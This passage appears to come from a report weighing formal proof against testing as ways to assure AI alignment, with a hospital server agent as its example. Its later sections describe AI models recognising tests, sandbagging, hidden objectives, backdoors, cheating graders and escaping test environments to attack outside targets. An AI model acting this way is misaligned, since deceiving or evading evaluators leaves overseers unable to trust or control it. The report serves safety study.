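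The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools and methods. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification exposed another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but plenty could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

To make proofs about the kernel easier, Klein and colleagues kept hardware drivers outside it, ran it on a single processor and left interrupts mostly switched off. Even so, after one change to less than 5% of the code, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. Retraining a neural network can change every weight at once, and nobody designed the weights to make a proof easier.

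DARPA, the US military's research agency, later tested verified software on real vehicles in its HACMS programme. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, reports that seL4 and other verified components held up under sustained attack, including on a helicopter. Ammann adds that the effort of proving has historically scaled badly with the size of the system.

The strongest evidence may come from compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a tool that generates random C programs and used it over three years to report more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code. One of them was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's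 meaning. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes their finding that CompCert had none of the middle-stage errors they found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors.

These are small programs by modern standards. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement about whether verification is practical beyond a few expensive projects, but verification clearly works.

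### Bugs around the verified part

In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that keep data consistent across several computers. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quoted their summary, which reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers, gave users wrong results or invalidated the verification guarantee. Faria (2017), replying under the same title, thought the summary could mislead and quoted a further passage. The bugs were in the specifications, in the tools that ran the verifier, and in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. The team found none in the verified protocols, although they had spent more than eight months looking there.

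According to *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, a specification may guarantee too little or too much, for example about whether a request takes effect at most once. The theorem about the server agent's permission gate guarantees too little, because it covers which commands the gate forwards but not what happens to them afterwards. If the network software delivers an approved restore twice, an hour apart, the second delivery wipes out an hour of new records. The theorem still holds, because the gate forwarded the command only once.

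Supporters of proof can fairly cite this study, since the verified parts were as good as promised. It also shows that the hospital group should spend its testing budget on everything the gate interacts with.

### Security proofs that failed

Cryptographers have to state what an intelligent opponent cannot do, which is closer to the alignment problem than stating what a kernel does, but their proofs have a worse record than proofs about kernels. Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme, which people called provably secure, uses a public number n that is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message m, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. To read the message, the recipient has to find a square root of that remainder, which is easy for someone who knows the primes.

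Rabin's proof that a root-finder could also factor n works roughly as follows. You choose a number r, divide r² by n, and give the remainder to the root-finder, which returns a root s. The remainder normally has four roots, and the root-finder has no information about which one you chose. Half the time s will be neither r nor n − r, and then the difference between r and s shares a prime factor with n. For example, if n = 77 and r = 10, then r² is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. Another root of 23 is 32, because 32² = 1,024 also leaves 23. The difference between 32 and 10 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77.

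According to MIRI's post on proof and security, Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, later pointed out that an attacker might trick the legitimate user into decrypting a number of the attacker's choice. The user would then be finding square roots for the attacker, who could use them to work out the primes. Rabin's theorem was correct, and its proof even contains the method for this attack, but his formal requirement left out an opponent who could ask for decryptions.

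In other cases the proof itself was wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme called OMS with a proof of its security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. The four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. A proof checker would very probably have rejected the OMS proof, but it would have accepted Rabin's.

Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, feared both kinds of failure in a proof that an AI is friendly. In an online discussion, he noted that cryptographers still make these mistakes after decades of research into how to write security proofs. He expected proofs about AI to be far more error-prone, and thought there would not be decades to refine them. When someone objected that proofs about ordinary algorithms fail much less often, Dai suggested two reasons. People can run an algorithm and discard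 it if it gives wrong answers, and it is easier to say what a correct algorithm does than what a secure system prevents. He thought friendliness was worse than security in both respects.

Machine checking has largely dealt with Dai's worry about wrong proofs, but his worry about wrong definitions is still as serious. The shortage of time is more obvious now that companies replace their models every few months. By his comparison, the permission gate's theorem is safer than a theorem about the agent's good intentions would be, because it resembles a claim about an algorithm.

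### Networks with billions of weights

Researchers can prove simple properties of small networks. For example, they can prove that no slight change to a particular image will alter the label the network gives it. A common method is to calculate bounds layer by layer. Researchers start with a known range for each input, work out the range within which each neuron's output in the first layer must lie, then do the same for the next layer.

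The bounds tend to become too loose to be useful. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true answer is always 0. A method that tracks only ranges does not record that the two copies are equal, so it gives a range of −2 to 2. If each layer doubled the error, a bound after 30 layers would be about a billion times too wide. Better methods track how neurons are related, but they need much more computation.

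In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular library for testing software, calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". He says even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. He also says a proof that treats a computer's numbers as exact is irrelevant to the real model. For example, ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0 for (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶, because it has no room for the last digit. His objection to such proofs is a little too harsh, since a proof can include a bound on rounding errors, although this makes the proof harder.

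Steve Omohundro, one of the most committed supporters of proof, agrees with skeptics that directly verifying transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, is unlikely to be practical. He would instead use proof in a gatekeeper between the network and the world. So neither side expects anyone to verify a frontier model's weights directly with current methods.

Omohundro also argues that verification should rarely be much harder than good engineering. A competent programmer has an informal argument for why a program works, and he estimates that a formal version is only about four to ten times as long. This is a good point about the gate, but nobody has an informal argument for why billions of trained weights will never lead the server agent to erase a record, so there is nothing to formalise.

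Ammann describes a possible way round this: training a second network to produce a certificate. One classic certificate is a quantity that falls at every step until a system settles down, as the energy of a swinging pendulum does. Finding such a quantity may be very hard, but checking it is much easier. She hopes to apply this method to networks that control physical equipment, such as part of a power grid. Engineers can describe the state of a grid with numbers, and stability has an agreed definition, but it is less clear what quantity should fall at every step when an agent is reading its email.

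### What undecidability rules out

Some critics believe that mathematics rules out a general method for proving alignment. They rely on Rice's theorem of 1953, which applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof, which can be adapted to the server agent. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P, then erases the patient records if P finishes. This agent is safe only if P runs forever. An algorithm that could correctly classify every possible agent as safe or unsafe could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

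Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but stress that it is about arbitrary programs, which developers don't have to deploy. A developer can start with components proven to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which still allows infinitely many different systems. A verifier can also reject any system it can't prove safe. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, but it means rejecting some safe systems too.

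Checking every input is not a practical alternative, because a single message of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible versions.

Melo and colleagues' simplest construction adds a judge, a function that takes the network's input and output and returns true or false. The permission gate is one example. If the judge returns false, the system sends a harmless standard output instead. Every output the system sends therefore passes the judge, whatever the network computes, provided that the network and the judge always finish running.

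An agent acts in a loop, so a judge that sees one output at a time can miss harm that builds up over several actions. The server agent might cancel a backup on Monday because a disk is full, then wipe another disk on Tuesday because it looks unused. Either action could be harmless alone, but together they could lose a day's records. Melo and colleagues recommend that every system be guaranteed to stop after a limited number of steps, so that it is possible to compute whether the system is aligned, although the computation may still take far too long.

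Undecidability is therefore a weak objection to proof, because it rules out a perfect test for all AI systems, which the hospital group doesn't need. Melo and colleagues think the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is about that difficulty. He wants formal verification as one method among several, but he sees large gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. The difficulty remains, he says, when a developer supplies a world model, a specification and a verifier. The developer has "just moved it around a bit", because people still have to be convinced that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

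Andrew Dickson made a longer version of this case in 2024, using the Perseverance rover that landed on Mars. Engineers had verified some of the rover's software. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his observation that the guarantee covered only bugs in the program, not the physical landing or even a short circuit in the rover's computer. Dickson also cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more extreme doubt from Ben Goertzel, who says that the next revision of physics could make a proof about a real-world AI irrelevant.

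"In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI" gives the main reply, that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For the server agent, engineers don't need to know how long each backup will take if they can be sure that none takes more than an hour. This answers Dickson's claim that a proof needs complete data about the starting conditions.

Setting a cautious range for every variable in the model works well for quantities that the engineers have thought of. It helps much less with a route that they have overlooked, like the package registry through which OpenAI's agents escaped in July, because the model has no variable for it.

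The two sides have argued most about machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds thought Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a proof that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, and said this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro has since replied that they meant a much simpler proof, that the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The critics had some reason to read them the other way, since in 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of designs that were "provably safe for humans". "In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI" makes the more ambitious suggestion of checking whether any protein in a virus could get it into a human cell, and refusing the sequence if so, though this would also block some useful gene therapies.

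Both suggestions, like the permission gate, replace a question nobody can answer with a stricter rule that a machine can apply. Whether this counts as solving the problem depends on how much useful work the rule forbids and whether the board or the engineers chose it well.

Another proposal avoids writing most of the specification. In a "black-box simplex" design, a capable but untrusted controller runs the system while a simple, trusted one stands by. Before each step, the engineers check only that the simple controller could still return the system to a safe state, so they don't have to prove that the capable one is safe. The hospital group could let the agent do almost anything to a server as long as a tested backup on a separate disk could restore it within the hour. This would work well for erased records but not for records copied to an outside machine, which no controller can bring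 back.

### Stating alignment itself

The defenders of guaranteed safety do not propose to prove that an AI system is aligned, as this report defines alignment. "In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI" says the aim is to contain an advanced AI while people get useful work out of it, not to guide its goals, intentions or thoughts. The post describes the approach as best suited to fields with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. It describes the approach as not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety.

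A first attempt to state alignment precisely might be that in every situation, the agent does something its users would accept if they understood it. To express this mathematically, the engineers would need a function that returns what each user would accept. But users can disagree, as when a hospital administrator wants tonight's update installed and the night nurse wants her medication charts to stay open. Choosing a formula to settle their disagreement means deciding how to run the hospital, which the engineers have no particular right to do.

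The requirement that the agent pursue no aims of its own is even harder to specify. Two agents could send identical commands for ten years, one because it follows instructions and the other because it is waiting for a better opportunity. A specification of their behaviour can distinguish them only if it covers a situation in which they act differently. Otherwise it has to refer to something inside the network, and nobody knows what formula over the weights corresponds to having an aim. MIRI, which hoped for more from proof than almost anyone, thought friendliness would be much harder to specify than security because it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are "notoriously bad" at.

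The hospital group can still state precisely which commands are permitted and, with more effort and less certainty, which outcomes would be worst, such as the loss or leak of patient records. A theorem about either would be valuable but, like the gate theorem, would not show that the agent is aligned.

### When AI writes the proofs

Most of these arguments date from before AI systems could write proofs in large numbers, which could save a lot of work. Trustworthy Systems estimates that seL4 took about 25 person-years, 20 of them spent on the proof. If an AI had written the proof without human effort, the project would have taken four-fifths less work. The abstract specification took only about four person-months, because the team knew what a kernel should do. For the server agent, the specification could easily take most of the work instead, with years of argument about what counts as harm.

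AI can also help with specifications by turning a plain-language rule into a formal one, or by searching for a case in which the rule permits something absurd. But an AI cannot settle whether forty minutes without medication charts is severe, since that depends on what the hospital and its patients are prepared to accept. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of this step, with AI checking that they haven't forgotten anything.

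Handing the proofs to an AI may also have a hidden drawback. During the first stage of their proof, Klein and colleagues made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to a more detailed one, and about half of these changes related to bugs in the design. People who struggle with a proof learn where their specification is wrong. An AI told to finish the proof might learn the same thing and quietly weaken the specification until the proof goes through. The hospital group would need to review every change the AI made to the specification, however quickly it produced the proof.

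The British government's research agency ARIA has had to adjust to proofs becoming easier to produce. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". He wanted to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified gatekeeper. The programme had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the machine learning this would need.

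In November 2025 he cancelled that part. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. He turned to a wider set of tools for mathematical assurance. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control.

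Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its second plan in May 2026. She moved the £18 million to the tools and wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. One group of projects therefore aims to help people do this, and another is about how people affected by a system could agree on the risks they will accept.

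According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million and now funds teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI for much of the work. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks each finished system.

Both sides can claim support from this history. Dalrymple gave up the machine-learning work because AI was improving faster than he had planned for, and that improvement should make proofs easier to produce. But the programme has begun with software, where it is relatively easy to say what should never happen, and its political aim has become more modest. A verified firewall would be very useful, but it is much closer to the permission gate than to an aligned agent.

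### What would settle the matter

A public trial could settle much of the dispute about specifications. One group would write a world model and a specification for a real hospital network, and an AI would prove that the gate and surrounding software meet the specification under that model. A second group, including nurses and administrators, would then spend several months trying to cause serious harm.

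If the attackers succeeded mainly by breaking the proved software, either the proofs would be flawed or the software would not match its model. If they mostly found harms that the specification allowed or the world model omitted, Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson would be right that the difficulty had only moved to the specification and the world model. If 30 independently specified networks survived without serious harm, the rule of three would suggest that fewer than about one in ten such networks has a hole that these attackers can find.

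ARIA's attacks on verified software are the closest thing to such a trial, but they test components under the builders' stated threat models. Good results would add to the record of seL4 and CompCert. They wouldn't show whether engineers can specify the harms an agent might do in a hospital.

To prove alignment itself, someone would first have to publish a formal definition and let critics attack it. The critics would try to describe an agent that meets the definition but is plainly working against its users. If they failed for several years, with good access and a real reward for success, the definition would deserve some trust. Someone would then have to prove that a network with billions of weights satisfies the definition before the developer replaced that network.

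## Do good test results carry over to deployment?

No proof covers how the server agent will use the commands it is allowed to send, so that part of its safety case depends on tests. Anyone who relies on those tests makes two assumptions, either of which can fail on its own: that the agent will meet similar situations in the hospital, and that it will behave in them as it did in the tests.

We can sort the agent's tasks into types. If type i makes up a share dᵢ of the real work, and the agent fails on it with probability pᵢ in deployment, the overall failure rate in deployment is Σ dᵢpᵢ. The testers measure Σ tᵢqᵢ, where tᵢ is the type's share of the tests and qᵢ is the probability that the agent fails on it during testing.

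Suppose the agent behaves identically in testing and deployment, so p and q are equal. It takes a severe action in one in 100 million routine tasks and in one in 100,000 emergencies. If one test in 1,000 is an emergency, the overall rate of severe actions in testing is about one in 50 million, well within the limit. In a week of deployment when an intruder has got into the network and 5% of tasks are emergencies, the rate is about one in 2 million, five times the limit.

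Developers can correct for a wrong mix of tasks by reporting results for each type separately, but only for the types they thought to include. OpenAI avoids some of this guesswork by building tests from records of real work. In its simulated deployment of GPT-6 Astra, it kept the earlier part of each recorded employee conversation, had the new model produce the next turn, and used another model to imitate the software tools. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company warns that its employees' work differs from its customers', so these figures are a better guide to internal use than to customer use.

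A change in behaviour is harder to correct for. If the agent acts differently whenever somebody tests it, more tests will only produce more misleading results.

### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Researchers usually measure this evaluation awareness by searching a model's chain of thought for remarks about a test. In its simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found such remarks in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found them in 41.1% of its runs with GPT-6 Astra and 27.7% of those with the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At GPT-6 Astra's maximum reasoning setting, Apollo found them in 50.6% of runs.

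The trend has continued. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested.

These figures are probably too low. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats stated awareness as a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for unstated awareness with a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from a network's internal activity whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. The probe scored above 0.7 for all six models studied, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It may partly detect differences in how people write the two kinds of prompt, so the scores don't prove that the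 models hold anything like a belief about being tested.

A good test result is weaker evidence if the agent can recognise tests, because a badly behaved agent would also pass any test it recognised. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the server agent is badly behaved in this way, and that such an agent would misbehave in 10% of the tests it didn't recognise. The server agent then passes 50 tests. The table assumes that the tests are independent.

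| Share of tests the bad agent recognises | Chance that it passes all 50 | Remaining probability that the agent is bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Half | 7% | 7% |
| 90% | 59% | 37% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

An agent that recognises half its tests can still be tested with some extra effort. Testing loses most of its value as that share rises from half to all, and measured recognition rates are rising.

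Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how hard it is to infer alignment from good test results. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and because the model mentioned being tested so often, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

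### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model that notices a test may still behave as usual, so developers try to measure how much noticing affects the results. The simplest method is to exclude every run in which a model mentioned being tested. When OpenAI did this with its simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. The runs in which a model mentioned being tested therefore don't explain the improvement, though models might still have noticed tests without saying so, and that could explain it.

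Another method is to tell the model what to believe about its situation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model whose answers contain a marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment reduced the marker much less, perhaps because a deployed model can still face a test. A tester who tells the server agent "this is the live hospital network" can't assume that the agent will treat it that way.

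Researchers can also steer a model, which means finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with recognising a test and suppressing it while the model runs. The results are mixed:

- With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that suppression in some cases made misaligned actions more likely, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* recounts.
- With Claude Mythos Preview, it made the model more cooperative with people seeking to misuse it but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings.
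- With Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, it left a measure of self-preservation almost unchanged, as *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports. Steering the same model the other way, to make it more aware, lowered the measure from 56.7% to 39.9%.

The Nemotron result is reassuring about that one measurement, since the model rarely mentioned a test to begin with, but less so about future models. A version of the same model that was more aware of being tested would have looked safer than it was.

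Part of the confusion may be that "awareness" of being tested covers several things. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, separated remarks such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from remarks about a test of the model's boundaries. When they gave Qwen3-32B a set of risky requests, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought its ability was being tested. They also inserted remarks of each kind into runs that had contained neither, and 10 of 11 insertions moved compliance in the predicted direction. A developer who reports cutting awareness by 80% may have removed mostly the remarks about ability and left the ones about boundaries, which matter more.

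A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make a bad result hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody could be hurt, the 60 runs would be much weaker evidence of danger. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly said that parts of their surroundings were simulated before they acted outside their limits. A model that makes this mistake in a real setting,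 such as a hospital, could do harm without intending to.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Both reactions are defensible. The average effect may well be small today, but nobody has a correction factor for the next model, and a safety case has to be about a particular model.

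### Sandbagging and hidden aims

A model can also mislead testers by sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. For the server agent, this matters most when engineers test whether it can get round the permission gate, because an agent that could but held back would seem safely contained. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could evade monitors built to detect sandbagging. OpenAI did not report that the model sandbags unprompted.

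Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute to test whether people could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests. A red team trained five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt, and the other three were decoys with odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. It classified one of the five correctly, wrongly flagging all three decoys and missing one of the sandbagging models. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

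More encouragingly, the same experiment found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test brought out its full ability every time. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so the blue team couldn't use this to identify the ones that were, but a developer who only wants an accurate measurement doesn't need to know which is which. The method requires a correct answer to train on, though, and the hospital group's engineers don't have one for a way round the gate that they haven't discovered. Taylor and colleagues add that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

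Hidden aims are even harder to detect, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an early blind audit of a model trained with a concealed objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or a habit of flattering users, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

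With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the network's internal activity helped less overall, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered success to 22.3%. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when the target had learned its planted behaviour from documents describing it, but the gains largely disappeared when the target had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing.

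These figures could understate how well auditing works, since the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working alone. But all 56 models had something to find, and the investigator could guess ten times. A real auditor has to consider that there may be nothing wrong, and the blue team's three false accusations suggest how difficult that is. The hospital group would also be looking for an aim that nobody had planted and that might not fit any of the auditors' categories.

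### Triggers that no tester can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a model can have hidden behaviours that no practical test can detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, so that a customer who knows the secret can change a few digits of the requested amount and always get the loan.

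Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Put simply, the dishonest company adds a check to an honest model. If certain small details of the input form a valid signature on the rest, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives its normal answer. To find an input on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe would take an impractical amount of computation. Random testing would almost certainly miss such an input. If one input in 2¹²⁸ carried a valid signature, 30 million random tests would have about one chance in 10³¹ of finding one.

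That construction hides the backdoor from someone who can only query the model, and a second one hides it even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. In the second, the company follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the "random" numbers it starts from. Telling the resulting model from one without a backdoor would require solving a mathematical problem thought to be infeasible to solve.

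The theorem is about classifiers, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger version only for some simple kinds of network. It assumes a dishonest trainer who understands cryptography, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces undetectable aims. But it refutes the idea that enough testing must eventually expose any hidden behaviour, and it gives the hospital group a reason to care who trained the agent as well as how the agent performs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training itself, with random numbers that the trainer didn't choose.

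Most backdoors that researchers have planted in language models work differently. In the best-known case, the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a trigger planted only through the labels on training examples can't have the protection of a digital signature. Planting the trigger this way requires the training procedure to learn it from those examples, so a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure and learn it too.

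Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of the trigger at work, though, and these are usually available only after somebody has found some or an incident has happened. The result would help the hospital group understand an attack and block the next one, but it wouldn't help much before the first attack.

A trigger can also be a routine event rather than a secret password. Suppose the server agent behaved well until it saw a new software update carrying its supplier's genuine signature. Testers can't forge that signature, and replaying old updates wouldn't set off the trigger. It would be sensible to get round this by sending the agent live updates on a copy of the network.

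### When a model cheats on the test

A test score depends on how testers count runs in which the model cheated. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, but 20 of those only by exploiting a flaw in the grading program. Its score is 80% if the testers accept everything, 60% if they count the cheating as failure, and 75% if they discard the 20 runs. None of these is clearly the right measure of ability, because the agent might have solved some of the 20 tasks if the flaw hadn't been there.

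The size of the problem varies widely between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, the firm that also attacked GPT-6 Astra with hidden instructions. Across 25 scenarios, the cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate is better, but it might also mean the model recognises the trap.

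Testers should report any cheating as a separate result in the safety case. If a server agent edits the test log to make a failed backup look successful, it might also falsify a hospital's log once deployed there.

### Safe tests and informative tests

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that testing fails altogether for sufficiently capable agents that plan far ahead. Such an agent has a reason to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the opportunity. A safe test gives it no real opportunity, but a capable agent may notice this and behave well, so the result is uninformative. Giving the agent a real opportunity would be informative but unsafe, because the agent may take it. They conclude that governments should not let developers build these agents.

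The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a test of this argument. The agents escaped from their test environment while OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with very difficult exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and didn't restart one large training run until 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened permissions across its research systems.

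Part of this fits the dilemma well, since OpenAI had designed a safe test and learned something important only because the test turned out to be unsafe. Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations during its own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

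But OpenAI's agents attacked during a test, when an agent waiting for its best opportunity would have behaved well. In response to the incident, OpenAI built its planted-target test, in which an agent could attack something with no real victim. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half of its runs, and in some runs it even reasoned about how the trap was constructed. So a test could be both safe and informative, at least for that model.

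The dilemma is harder to dismiss for GPT-6 Astra, which made no attacks on the planted target. When a safe test catches an agent misbehaving, the result is informative whatever the agent believes about the test. Only a clean result is ambiguous, and developers need clean results to deploy. The dilemma therefore gets stronger as models get better at passing tests, even if they really are better behaved.

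The danger of an informative test depends on what the agent could do if it escaped. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. As long as agents remain this limited, developers can tolerate some tests that go wrong. The server agent's testers can reduce the danger further by giving the agent real opportunities to take forbidden but easily reversed actions, such as reading a folder of invented patient records.

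### The first dangerous failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, argue that engineers normally learn from failures, but that AI developers will run out of chances to do so because nobody can learn from the failure of an AI capable of overpowering humanity. Developers have to do all their testing before a system reaches that point, but their methods have to work after it. This old worry about having only one attempt is an objection to testing in particular, because however many tests a weaker system passes, it passes them in a different situation.

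Those who disagree expect milder failures, with the same underlying causes, to come before the dangerous one. They argue that a system that works against its developers must at some stage have learned that this was worth doing, and that its early attempts are likely to be clumsy. Developers would notice one of these attempts, work out the cause and fix it, and so learn about the dangerous failure in advance.

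Pessimists reply that a system may pursue a rough substitute for what its designers wanted. The substitute works well until the system is capable enough to satisfy it in ways nobody intended, so there may be no milder version of the failure to study first. Pessimists also argue that even when there is a warning, developers may fix only the problem they saw.

So far the warnings have come, which supports the gradual view. An agent that attacks a company to pass a test is a very clear warning, and it did far less harm than a more capable agent might have done. OpenAI's response is harder to judge. The company says it did not build training exercises to imitate the planted-target test, so GPT-6 Astra's clean record on that test is some evidence of a general improvement. But in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, which were also based on recent real attacks, the same model went after outside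 targets in 12% of runs when nobody had mentioned the internet. The fix seems to have worked in one kind of situation but not fully carried over to a closely related one, which is what the pessimists feared.

The warnings may also become harder to notice. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and can do more without writing out any reasoning. If this continues, developers could see fewer of the milder failures even though they keep happening. A gradual increase in capability would then offer little reassurance, because the argument for gradual learning depends on people seeing each step.

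### Comparing predictions with real use

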